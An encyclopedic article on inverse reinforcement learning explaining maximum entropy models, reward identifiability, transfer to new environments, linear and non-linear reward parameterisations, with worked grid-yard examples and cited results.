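# Reward Function Parameterisation and Pre-training in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

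## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation by how good it is for the agent, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) derived three early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later uses that range from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's recorded flights.

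### A robot in a yard

A delivery robot might have to cross a yard from a gate to a loading dock. The yard is a grid of cells, some paved and some muddy. Each cell is a state, and each move to a neighbouring cell is an action. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. They are deterministic in a dry yard, where every move succeeds, but not on ice, where the wheels might slip and carry the robot to a different cell.

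Suppose the true reward is −1 for each paved cell the robot enters, −4 for each muddy cell and 0 at the dock, where the trip ends. A short route crosses two muddy cells, and a detour crosses four paved ones. Later rewards are discounted: the reward at step t, counting from t = 0, is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return. With γ = 0.9, the return is −4 − 3.6 = −7.6 for the muddy route and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 ≈ −3.44 for the paved one. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and here it takes the paved detour. The states, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward together make up a Markov decision process.

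Someone who knows the yard now drives the robot by remote control while a computer logs each cell and move. Each log is a demonstration, and the driver is the expert. In Arora and Doshi's formal statement, the inverse problem is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given every part of the decision process except the reward. In the yard, the learner must infer from the logs how much worse mud is than paving.

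Recovering the driver's reward is more useful than copying the driver's moves cell by cell if the yard may change. A copied rule like "at this cell, go east" no longer makes sense once the mud has moved. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy unusable, while a reward still applies and at most needs extending to new states. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same idea, that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task.

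How accurate the learned reward must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two motives for IRL. Someone who only wants to imitate the expert can use an incorrect reward if it leads to good imitation. For example, the algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) finds a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Someone who wants to know the expert's preferences, or to reuse the reward elsewhere, needs a more accurate reward.

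### The maximum entropy model

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how the two relate. Perfect optimality is the obvious one, but it is brittle: if the driver cuts through the mud once in ten trips, no reward that makes the paving strictly better can account for the log. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a softer rule for deterministic dynamics. The probability of a trajectory ζ grows with the exponential of its total reward R(ζ):

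P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziebart and colleagues add up rewards without discounting, so the muddy route through the yard totals −8 and the paved one −4. If these were the only routes, the model would make the paved one e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the muddy one. The model therefore allows mistakes, but those that lose a lot of reward are rare.

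The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrations' averages, such as the number of muddy cells per trip. The principle selects the most uncertain of these distributions, which adds no preference beyond the data. As a result, routes with equal total reward get equal probability. Some earlier models lacked this property because they applied the exponential to each action separately. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues with three equally good routes between two points, the action-by-action model assigns 50% to one route and 25% to each of the others, while the maximum entropy model assigns a third to each.

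The simple formula is wrong when the dynamics are random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that multiplying it by the transition probabilities produces a model of a risk-seeking agent, in effect one that can choose how chance events turn out. Suppose the expert must choose between a sure payment of 2 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰, about 15.7, compared with e², about 7.4, for the sure payment. It therefore predicts that the expert gambles 68% of the time.

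The causal version of the model repairs this by taking the average over outcomes before the exponential. It defines a "soft" value V for each state and Q for each action by working backwards from the end of the task:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next states)

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a))

The probability of action a in state s is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which gives 18% for the gamble. When the dynamics are deterministic, the causal version reduces to the original one. Econometricians had already derived the same equations from a standard model of dynamic discrete choice, in which people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but random shocks that the observer cannot see shift their utility. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models match with suitable scaling, so records of behaviour alone are not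 enough to distinguish them.

### Demonstrated visits minus expected visits

Fitting the model means adjusting the reward until the demonstrations become as likely as possible. For deterministic dynamics the calculation is short. Write n(s, ζ) for the number of times trajectory ζ visits state s. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of n(s, ζ) × r(s) over all states, so the log-likelihood of one demonstration is

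log P(ζ) = Σ n(s, ζ) r(s) − log Z

Differentiate with respect to the reward of one state s. The first term gives n(s, ζ), the visits in the demonstration. In the second, every possible trajectory ζ′ contributes n(s, ζ′) exp(R(ζ′)) / Z, which is its number of visits to s times its probability. Those contributions add up to the visits to s that the model expects under the current reward. Averaged over the demonstrations, the result is

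gradient for r(s) = demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s

A cell's reward should rise if the expert enters the cell more often than the current reward predicts, and fall if the expert enters it less often. At the maximum, the expert's visit counts match the predicted counts wherever the reward is free to vary. Gleave and Toyer derive a gradient of the same form for the causal model, using discounted visit counts.

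In practice the reward is rarely a free number for each state. It is a function with adjustable weights θ, and the chain rule then splits the gradient into two factors, as Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. One factor is the difference in visits. The other is the derivative of the reward with respect to θ, and it alone depends directly on the form of the reward function. A weighted sum of features and a deep network can therefore share one training procedure:

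1. Compute the reward of every state from the current weights.
2. Solve the decision process for the soft policy that this reward implies.
3. Run that policy forward from the start state to obtain the expected visits.
4. Subtract them from the demonstrated visits, pass the difference back through the reward function, update the weights and repeat.

Solving the decision process on every pass takes the most computation. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected visits with one backward and one forward sweep over the states. This avoids listing all trajectories, which would be impractical because their number grows exponentially with their length.

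The smallest case has one step and two options, A and B. The expert picks A 75% of the time. If B's reward is fixed at 0 and A's reward is r, the model's probability of A is e^r / (e^r + 1). At r = 0 that probability is 0.5, and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A step of that size raises r to 0.25, where the probability of A is 0.56 and the gradient is 0.19. The gradient reaches zero when e^r = 3, or r = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the expert had picked A every time, the gradient would have stayed positive at every finite r and the reward would have grown without limit. A penalty on large weights, such as the weight decay that Wulfmeier and colleagues use, prevents this.

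### Many rewards for one behaviour

A constant reward makes every policy optimal when all trajectories have the same length, so it is consistent with anything an optimal expert might do. The maximum entropy model rules out a constant reward for the 75% expert, but adding the same number to the rewards of A and B does not change the choice probabilities. In longer tasks, shaping (adding a discounted difference of state potentials) also leaves these probabilities unchanged.

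Fixing B's reward at 0 hid this freedom. If both rewards are trained, their gradients are equal and opposite, so their sum stays constant. Gradient ascent that starts with both rewards at 0 ends near 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B. If both start at 5, it ends near 5.55 and 4.45. Both results fit the expert perfectly and differ only because of their starting values.

That difference is harmless because it changes no decision here. Gleave and Toyer point out that other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. A measure of accuracy should count only the differences that change the optimal policy. Arora and Doshi explain why the two obvious measures fail. Comparing the reward values directly penalises a reward that is merely a rescaled copy of the true one. Counting the states in which two policies disagree gives every disagreement equal weight,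 although a wrong action in one critical state can ruin the whole task.

The usual score is therefore the expected value difference, which is the true return lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun compute it by subtracting this policy's expected return under the true reward from that of the truly optimal policy. Some work uses the expert's policy instead of the truly optimal one.

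In the yard, with a learned reward of −2 for paving and −10 for mud, the robot still crosses the paving, and the loss is 0, a perfect result. A learned reward of −3 for paving and −4 for mud also ranks mud below paving, but the gap is too small, so the robot goes through the mud, at a loss of 7.6 − 3.44 = 4.16.

A score of 0 in one environment is weak evidence that the learned reward will score 0 in another. A learned reward of −1 for paving and −1,000 for mud also scores 0 in this yard. But in a yard where the paved detour takes 30 cells, the true reward favours crossing two cells of mud. A robot using the learned reward takes the detour instead and loses about 2 in true reward. Computing the score also requires the true reward, so it is mostly limited to artificial tasks where the experimenter wrote the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes a distance that compares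 two rewards without training a policy.

### Three kinds of new environment

Researchers use "transfer" for tests of different difficulty. The new environment may have a different layout with the same features, a different start or goal, or different dynamics. The easiest common test changes only the layout. Levine and colleagues scatter coloured objects over a 32 × 32 grid, where the true reward depends on the distance to objects of certain colours. They learn a reward on one grid and score it on four others with the objects in new positions. The dynamics follow the same rule on every grid, including a 30% chance that a move goes in a random direction. A table of rewards for individual cells would be useless on the new grids. A reward computed from the distances can carry over if the learner has found the right distances, but a learner that relied on the wrong features may do well on the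 training grid and badly on the others.

Other tests keep the map and move the start or the goal. Moving the start is easier in theory. Skalse and Abate note that if two rewards have the same optimal policies in an environment, they still do after any change to the start states. This guarantee assumes unlimited data. With only a few demonstrations, a new start may lead to states the expert never visited.

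A new goal is harder to handle because it changes what counts as finishing the task. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh road types and turns in the same way wherever they are going, so that one set of weights could be used for every destination. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states and treated each taxi trip's destination as a state where negative reward stops accumulating. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a route chosen by expected travel time. The assumption seems to work well enough, at least for taxi drivers.

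A learned reward may not remain valid when the dynamics change. Arora and Doshi's remark that a reward survives such a change is true only of the expert's real reward. Suppose a move onto ice carries the robot into a puddle half the time and onto the dock half the time. The expert's choices depend only on the move's average reward, so rewards of −2 for the puddle and 4 for the dock fit exactly as well as 4 for the puddle and −2 for the dock. If better tyres let the robot reach the dock nine times in ten, the move averages 3.4 under the first reward and −1.4 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models of expert behaviour can guarantee the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

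*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that, for a wide class of models, the learned reward can be as far from the true one as the paper's distance measure allows, even when the new dynamics are close to the old ones. This contradicted the earlier presumption that a small change would do only limited damage. The result describes a worst case, which extra conditions can exclude. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives one condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers across small changes in the dynamics, and another under which a reward learned from two or more experts in sufficiently different dynamics transfers across any change.

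The negative results also assume that any function of state, action and next state might be the reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the results may not hold for a smaller set of candidates. Their example is an extreme case in which only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor doesn't matter. In every practical system, the designer narrows the candidates by choosing a family of functions, such as weighted sums or neural networks, and the inputs those functions may depend on. The designer also chooses the initial weights, which can determine which reward is learned when several fit the demonstrations.

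## Linear rewards as weights on chosen features

The simplest way to narrow the candidates is to describe each state by a few measured properties, or features, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w · φ(s)

The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm learns only the weights w. In the yard, φ₁ could be 1 on paved cells and φ₂ could be 1 on muddy cells, with each equal to 0 everywhere else. The true reward is then linear with weights (−1, −4), and the algorithm has to learn two numbers instead of one for every cell. A table of rewards is the extreme case in which every state has its own feature.

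Because the reward is a sum, the weights come outside the expected return of a policy π:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted counts of each feature under the policy. They depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights. In the yard, they are (0, 1.9) for the muddy route and (3.439, 0) for the paved one. Their dot products with the weights (−1, −4) are −7.6 and −3.44, the same returns as before. Comparing the two routes under other weights only requires recomputing the dot products.

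### The linear programme of Ng and Russell

Ng and Russell began with a complete policy and asked which rewards make it optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one whose next states have the highest average value. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy's own actions, and P_a the matrix for an alternative action a. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when

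(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition step by step from the definition of an optimal policy. The condition is useful because it is linear in R, but it has the weakness that a reward of 0 everywhere satisfies it.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward with the widest gap in value between the policy's action and the next-best one, summed over the states. Doubling every reward would double the gap, so they capped the size of each reward. A further penalty on the sum of absolute rewards favours simple solutions by pushing many rewards to exactly zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably.

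The cap strongly affects the inferred rewards. Suppose an expert always chooses to end in state A rather than state B, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Without the penalty, the gap is widest when A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of −1, whether the expert's real preference is strong or slight. The cap therefore determines the size of the gap, since the expert's choices only show that A ranks above B.

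When there are too many states for a table, the programme searches for feature weights instead. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), it also checks the inequalities only at a sample of states, and penalises violations instead of forbidding them, since there may be no weights that make the policy optimal. A learner that has only recorded trajectories estimates values by averaging over them. The slides describe the original method as an important first step, but not a very practical or efficient one. More recently, *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) returns to linear programming, but aims to estimate a whole convex set of feasible rewards from a fixed dataset, so that a user can select one afterwards.

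### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the right weights. They looked for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, μ_E. If the distance between the two vectors is at most ε, then for any weights w

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖w‖ε

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). If the true weights have length at most 1, the policy's value is within ε of the expert's. The bound holds for all such weights, so the learner doesn't need the true ones.

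To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng keep a list of policies and repeat these steps:

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.

In the yard, suppose the robot can take the muddy route, take the paved detour, or circle on the paving forever. The expert takes the detour, and the list starts with the muddy route. The widest margin comes from weights of 0.88 for paving and −0.48 for mud, because the expert crosses more paving and less mud than the muddy route does. But paving now has a positive reward, so the best policy for these weights is to circle on it, which gives feature expectations of (10, 0). The next weights must give the expert a higher reward than both the muddy route and circling, and they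 are −0.19 for paving and −0.98 for mud. The best policy is now the expert's route, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops.

The imitation is perfect, but the weights make mud 5.3 times as bad as paving, when the true ratio is 4. Any ratio above about 1.81 would have produced the same route. Like the exaggerated mud penalty described earlier, this error would show up in a yard with a long enough detour. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover such a yard, because it applies only to the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

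Within that environment, the cost of the guarantee depends on the number of features k and not on the number of states. With features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,750 demonstrations, which is a cautious figure. If the true reward is not quite linear, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error of the linear approximation.

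The algorithm returns a list of policies rather than a single one, so the designer must choose one by inspection or let the agent draw one at random at the start of each run. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to convert this random mixture into a single policy with the same expected reward.

### A loss with no false minima

The maximum entropy model leads to the same matching condition. The derivative of a linear reward with respect to its weights is φ(s), so the difference in visits becomes a difference in feature counts:

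gradient for w = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts

At the best weights the two are equal.

The linear form also makes the fitting problem convex. Let f_ζ be the feature counts of trajectory ζ and f_E the average counts in the demonstrations. When the dynamics are deterministic, the loss (the negative log-likelihood of a demonstration) is

L(w) = log Σ exp(w · f_ζ) − w · f_E

where the sum runs over all trajectories. The matrix of second derivatives of L, called the Hessian, is the covariance matrix of the feature counts under the model. A covariance matrix is never negative in any direction, so the loss can curve upwards or be flat but can never curve downwards. Every local minimum is then a global one, and poor starting weights cannot trap the learner. A neural network has no such protection.

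The starting weights still affect the result along directions in which the loss is flat. If each option in the earlier choice between A and B has its own feature, and the model picks A with probability p, the Hessian is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The loss is flat in the direction (1, 1), which adds the same amount to both rewards, so training from 0 and training from 5 ended at different rewards that fitted equally well.

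*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the likelihood is no longer convex in general when the dynamics are random, because randomness in the transitions doesn't average out in a finite set of demonstrations. The paper recommends a different loss, which is the best achievable "soft" value minus the reward the expert collected in the demonstrations, both under the same weights. This loss is convex for any dynamics, and its gradient is still a difference in feature counts. It agrees with the likelihood when the dynamics are deterministic or the data are unlimited.

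### How fast the weights converge

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then ask how many demonstrations the convex loss needs. They assume a task of fixed length, independent demonstrations, and a reward that is linear in d bounded features with bounded weights. They also assume the loss has no flat directions. They do not assume that the demonstrations cover every state, or even that the expert follows a linear reward. If the expert does not follow one, the results describe convergence to the best linear approximation.

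Under these conditions, once the number of demonstrations n is large enough, the squared error in the weights and the excess gap between the expert's distribution of trajectories and the learned one both shrink in proportion to 1/n. Earlier analyses guaranteed only a 1/√n rate for the excess gap. Cutting that gap tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times implied by the older guarantee. When the dynamics are deterministic and the expert's reward is linear, the error is proportional to d/n, and no other estimator can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. The paper is purely theoretical, so how well these rates describe practical problems is an open question.

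The theorem multiplies the error in the weights by the Hessian, so a mistake counts for little if it barely changes behaviour. The measured error can therefore be small even when the weights are far off, as the choice between A and B shows. If B's reward is fixed at 0, A's reward r is the only weight and the Hessian is p(1 − p). The typical error in r after n demonstrations is then about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With 100 demonstrations by an expert who picks A 75% of the time, the typical error is about 0.23, compared with a true r of 1.10. If the expert picks A 99% of the time, the typical error is about 1.0, compared with a true r of 4.60. The near-perfect expert's demonstrations make it clear that A is better, but give a much less precise estimate of how much better.

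Along a flat direction, more demonstrations do not help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, the set of directions that the Hessian maps to zero. These directions correspond to shaping, changes in rewards that the agent can never reach, or a combination of the two. The kernel is the same at every weight vector, so a designer who knows the dynamics can compute it before anyone records a demonstration and see which combinations of weights the data will leave undetermined. If the muddy cells in a yard are exactly the sloped ones, the "mud" and "slope" features always have equal counts. The demonstrations can then determine only the sum of the two weights, so a robot that later meets a dry slope has no sound basis for judging it.

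### An order that no weights can produce

A linear reward fails in a different way when the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the robot unloads its parcel and x₂ is 1 if the robot is at the dock. The true reward is as follows:

| | x₂ = 1 (at the dock) | x₂ = 0 (elsewhere) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 1 (unloads) | +1 | −1 |
| x₁ = 0 (does not unload) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a reward must rank the feature values (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1) above (0, 1), and (1, 0) below (0, 0). A linear reward w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can't do both, because the first ranking requires w₁ to be positive and the second requires it to be negative. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it cancels from each comparison. The true reward in the coloured-object grids of Levine, Popović and Koltun has the same structure as this example.

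The fitting procedure does not reveal this problem. Suppose an expert chooses once among the four combinations, with probabilities that follow the maximum entropy model for the true reward. The expert unloads 61% of the time and is at the dock 73% of the time. The best linear fit, w₁ = 0.43 and w₂ = 1, reproduces both percentages exactly, so the gradient is zero and the loss is at its global minimum. Yet the learned reward is higher for unloading in the wrong place than for not unloading there, and the model unloads in the wrong place 16% of the time, compared with the expert's 7%. The average true reward falls from 0.46 to 0.28, and more data would not change any of these results.

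Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem, because the true reward is −x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The reward is still linear in its weights, so the loss is still convex. But it is hard to know which products to add. Twenty binary features have 190 pairwise products and about a million products of all sizes, and each product included adds a weight to learn.

### Readable weights and short demonstrations

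Despite these limits, a designer can inspect a linear reward as a short list of weights. Abbeel and Ng tested linear rewards in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The 15 features recorded the car's lane or side of the road and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. For the careful style, the algorithm gave weights of −0.077 to collisions, −0.044 to driving off the left side of the road, 0.032 to the right lane and about 0.008 to each of the other two lanes. For a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a positive weight of 0.234, which a designer could notice before letting the car drive.

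The weights still need careful interpretation, because they do not measure how often the expert does something. In another style, the driver spent 71% of the time off the road on the right and returned to the right lane to hit cars, yet the learned weights for the two positions were almost equal, at 0.056 and 0.059. There was also no true reward to compare the weights with, and the theory guarantees nothing about individual weights.

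The other advantage of a linear reward is that it has few weights, so it can be learned from few demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used a 128 × 128 grid with 16,384 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when they specified which regions had nonzero reward. The comparison favours the linear method somewhat, since the true reward was linear in exactly the features it received. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that copying can achieve the same d/n rate if the expert's policy has a simple form in d features. A linear reward therefore has an advantage over copying when the goal is simple but the behaviour that achieves it is complex.

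Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplement a small set of demonstrations with recordings of people whose skill is unknown. The total reward of a trajectory is w · f_ζ, so they can add a penalty for weights that give very different totals to similar trajectories. Their method improved on ordinary maximum entropy IRL in a highway problem and two grid worlds. The user must supply the measure of similarity, and recordings too unlike the expert's can make the result worse.

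### Features without hand-picking

All of this depends on choosing the right features. They could come from a pre-trained network, and the fast-rates analysis applies to such features as long as they are bounded. Two other methods derive features from the expert's behaviour.

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first fit a parametric policy to the demonstrations. If that policy is optimal, the derivative of its expected return with respect to each parameter is zero. This condition is linear in the action values Q(s, a), so its solutions form a vector space, and a standard matrix decomposition finds a basis for it. Subtracting the policy's average value in each state turns the basis into reward features. Any weighted sum of these features makes the derivative zero, but some sums make the expert's policy a minimum instead of a maximum,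 so the method looks for weights under which the return falls most sharply as the policy moves away from the expert's.

The method doesn't require solving the decision process for a candidate reward or knowing the dynamics. But the designer still has to choose the form of the policy, which determines which rewards qualify. In a yard with 25 cells and 5 actions, a policy with 10 parameters leaves at least 115 of the 125 dimensions unconstrained. Even the most flexible policy leaves 25, one for each state.

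In Metelli and colleagues' simulated taxi task with 100 demonstrations, new agents learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true reward, even when the expert's policy included 10% random exploration. Faster learning is useful, but it is weak evidence that the recovered reward is accurate. The recovered reward scores each action by how much better it is than the expert's average, so it gives immediate guidance that the true reward may not provide until the end of the task. The experiments did not test transfer, which looks difficult for this method because it assigns rewards only to the states and actions that the expert visited. The suggested default for the rest is a large penalty, so a robot in a rearranged yard would avoid whatever was unfamiliar.

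Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find features by assuming that the reward changes over time while the features stay the same. An animal that gets thirsty, for instance, gives more weight to water and less to home. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one time step, and K features generate all the columns, the matrix has rank at most K. The rewards that fit a known maximum entropy policy satisfy a set of linear equations, so the task is to find the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies them. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex substitute, and recover the features from its columns. The columns could also be the rewards of different agents. The method couldn't find the features from a single constant reward, because one column has rank 1 whatever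 the features are.

On a 5 × 5 grid with a home cell and a water cell, the method recovered both features up to a change of basis. The experimenters resolved this by aligning the result with the true features. They then used the learned reward in two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with "sticky" cells that usually hold the agent in place. The scores below are log-likelihoods of truly optimal behaviour under each policy, so values closer to zero are better.

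| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, reused without changes | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Optimal for a reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Optimal for a constant maximum entropy reward with the true features | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

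The low-rank reward transferred almost perfectly. In both grids, the constant reward did worse than reusing the old policy, even though it had the true features, because it could not represent weights that change.

These transfer results used the expert's exact policy, which is rarely available. The method needs the expert's action probabilities in every state at every time step, and estimating them from demonstrations can take a lot of data. Shehab and colleagues measured how much data was needed under a related assumption, a sparsity prior under which the reward switches as few times as possible. When the policy is known, their algorithm finds the exact minimum number of switches. When the policy was estimated on the small grid with five true switches, the algorithm found about one switch with 200,000 trajectories and needed 8 million to locate all five.

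## Non-linear rewards from boosting, Gaussian processes and neural networks

A designer who does not know which combinations of features matter can let an algorithm look for them. The earliest methods kept the reward linear and added new features during training. Later methods learned a non-linear function of the features, first with Gaussian processes and then with neural networks. These functions can represent rewards that a weighted sum of the features cannot, but their training loss is no longer convex, so the starting weights can affect how well the reward fits.

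### New features from planning errors

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, builds on maximum margin planning, a method for route planners that search for the lowest-cost path. The method treats costs as negative rewards and looks for feature weights that make the expert's route cost less than every alternative by a margin. To enforce the margin during training, it subtracts 1 from the cost of every cell off the expert's route before running the planner. Suppose the current weights give each paved cell a cost of 1 and each muddy cell a cost of 2.5. The expert's paved detour crosses four cells and costs 4, while the muddy route crosses two and costs 5, so an ordinary planner would choose the expert's route. After the subtraction, the muddy route costs only 3, and the planner chooses it instead. If the cost of paving stays at 1, the cost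 of mud has to rise to 3 before the error disappears.

Sometimes no weights remove the error, because the features are too poor. The boosted version, MMPBoost, then builds a new feature:

1. Fit the weights of the current features and plan a route with the margin included.
2. Label the cells on the planned route +1, because they should cost more, and the cells on the expert's route −1, because they should cost less.
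3. Train a small decision tree to predict these labels from the original features.
4. Apply the tree to every cell of every map, add its output as a new feature, and repeat.

Each tree is crude, but a weighted sum of many trees can approximate a complicated function. The trees also work on any new map that has the same original features.

Ratliff and colleagues tested this on routes that people had drawn on overhead images. The original features were the brightness of each pixel, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. The best linear cost was nearly the same everywhere, so the planner drew straight lines. With the boosted cost, the planner followed the human routes much more closely on a part of the landscape outside the training data. The first feature that boosting added was roughly a road detector. In a second test, the method learned from 301 examples of a person driving a large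 off-road robot. After a few rounds, its routes matched the driver's more closely than routes from a cost function engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. Both tests measured agreement with human routes because there was no true reward to compare against.

MMPBoost can produce negative costs, which many planners cannot handle. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell avoid this by adding each correction to the logarithm of the cost. Each correction then multiplies the cost by a positive factor (a correction of −0.5 divides it by about 1.65), so the cost stays positive. They call this family of methods LEARCH and applied it to legged robots, grasping and hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over rough ground.

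*Learning to Search* also points out that matching the expert's feature counts no longer guarantees matching the expert's reward when the reward is non-linear. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward whenever it is less than 2 metres from an obstacle. A route through points 1 and 5 metres from the obstacle has the same summed distance from it as a route through two points 3 metres away, but only the first route loses reward.

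### Logical conjunctions

Another way to build features is to combine yes-or-no conditions with "and". The resulting conjunction, such as "near a red object and far from a blue one", equals 1 only when every condition holds. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large collection of simple features and build the conjunctions relevant to the expert's policy. They argue that their method has an advantage over MMPBoost, which builds each tree using only the expert's route and the planned one, because their optimisation accounts for a new feature's effect on every state.

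The method assumes that the expert is optimal. When Levine and colleagues later tested it on noisy demonstrations, it learned an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn conjunctions, but with a Bayesian method. They report that their method predicted taxi drivers' behaviour accurately from GPS records.

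The reward is still a weighted sum after the conjunctions are added, so a designer can read it as a list of rules. It is also piecewise constant, with jumps where a condition changes and flat regions everywhere else. A reward that changes smoothly with distance would need many conditions with closely spaced thresholds.

### A Gaussian process over features

The Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues replaces the list of features and weights with an assumption about similarity: states with similar features should have similar rewards. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with feature vectors x and x′:

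k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here β is the overall variance and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is 0, a difference in that feature has no effect on the reward. The algorithm learns the λs, and therefore which features matter, from the demonstrations.

Gaussian processes usually learn from examples of the function's output, but here nobody observes the rewards. The algorithm therefore chooses a set of feature vectors, called inducing points, and treats their rewards u as unknowns to be learned. The predicted reward of any other state is

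r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the inducing points, and K contains the covariances among the inducing points themselves.

Suppose the only feature is the distance to the nearest puddle, with β = λ = 1. The two inducing points are at distance 0, with a reward of −4, and distance 3, with a reward of 0. The formula predicts a reward of about −2.4 at distance 1 and −0.5 at distance 2.

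Training adjusts u and the kernel together to maximise the sum of two terms. The first is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, with rewards given by the formula. The second is the log-probability of u under the Gaussian process, which favours simple kernels and rewards that vary smoothly. The method can therefore treat an occasional odd move as a mistake instead of changing the reward to fit it.

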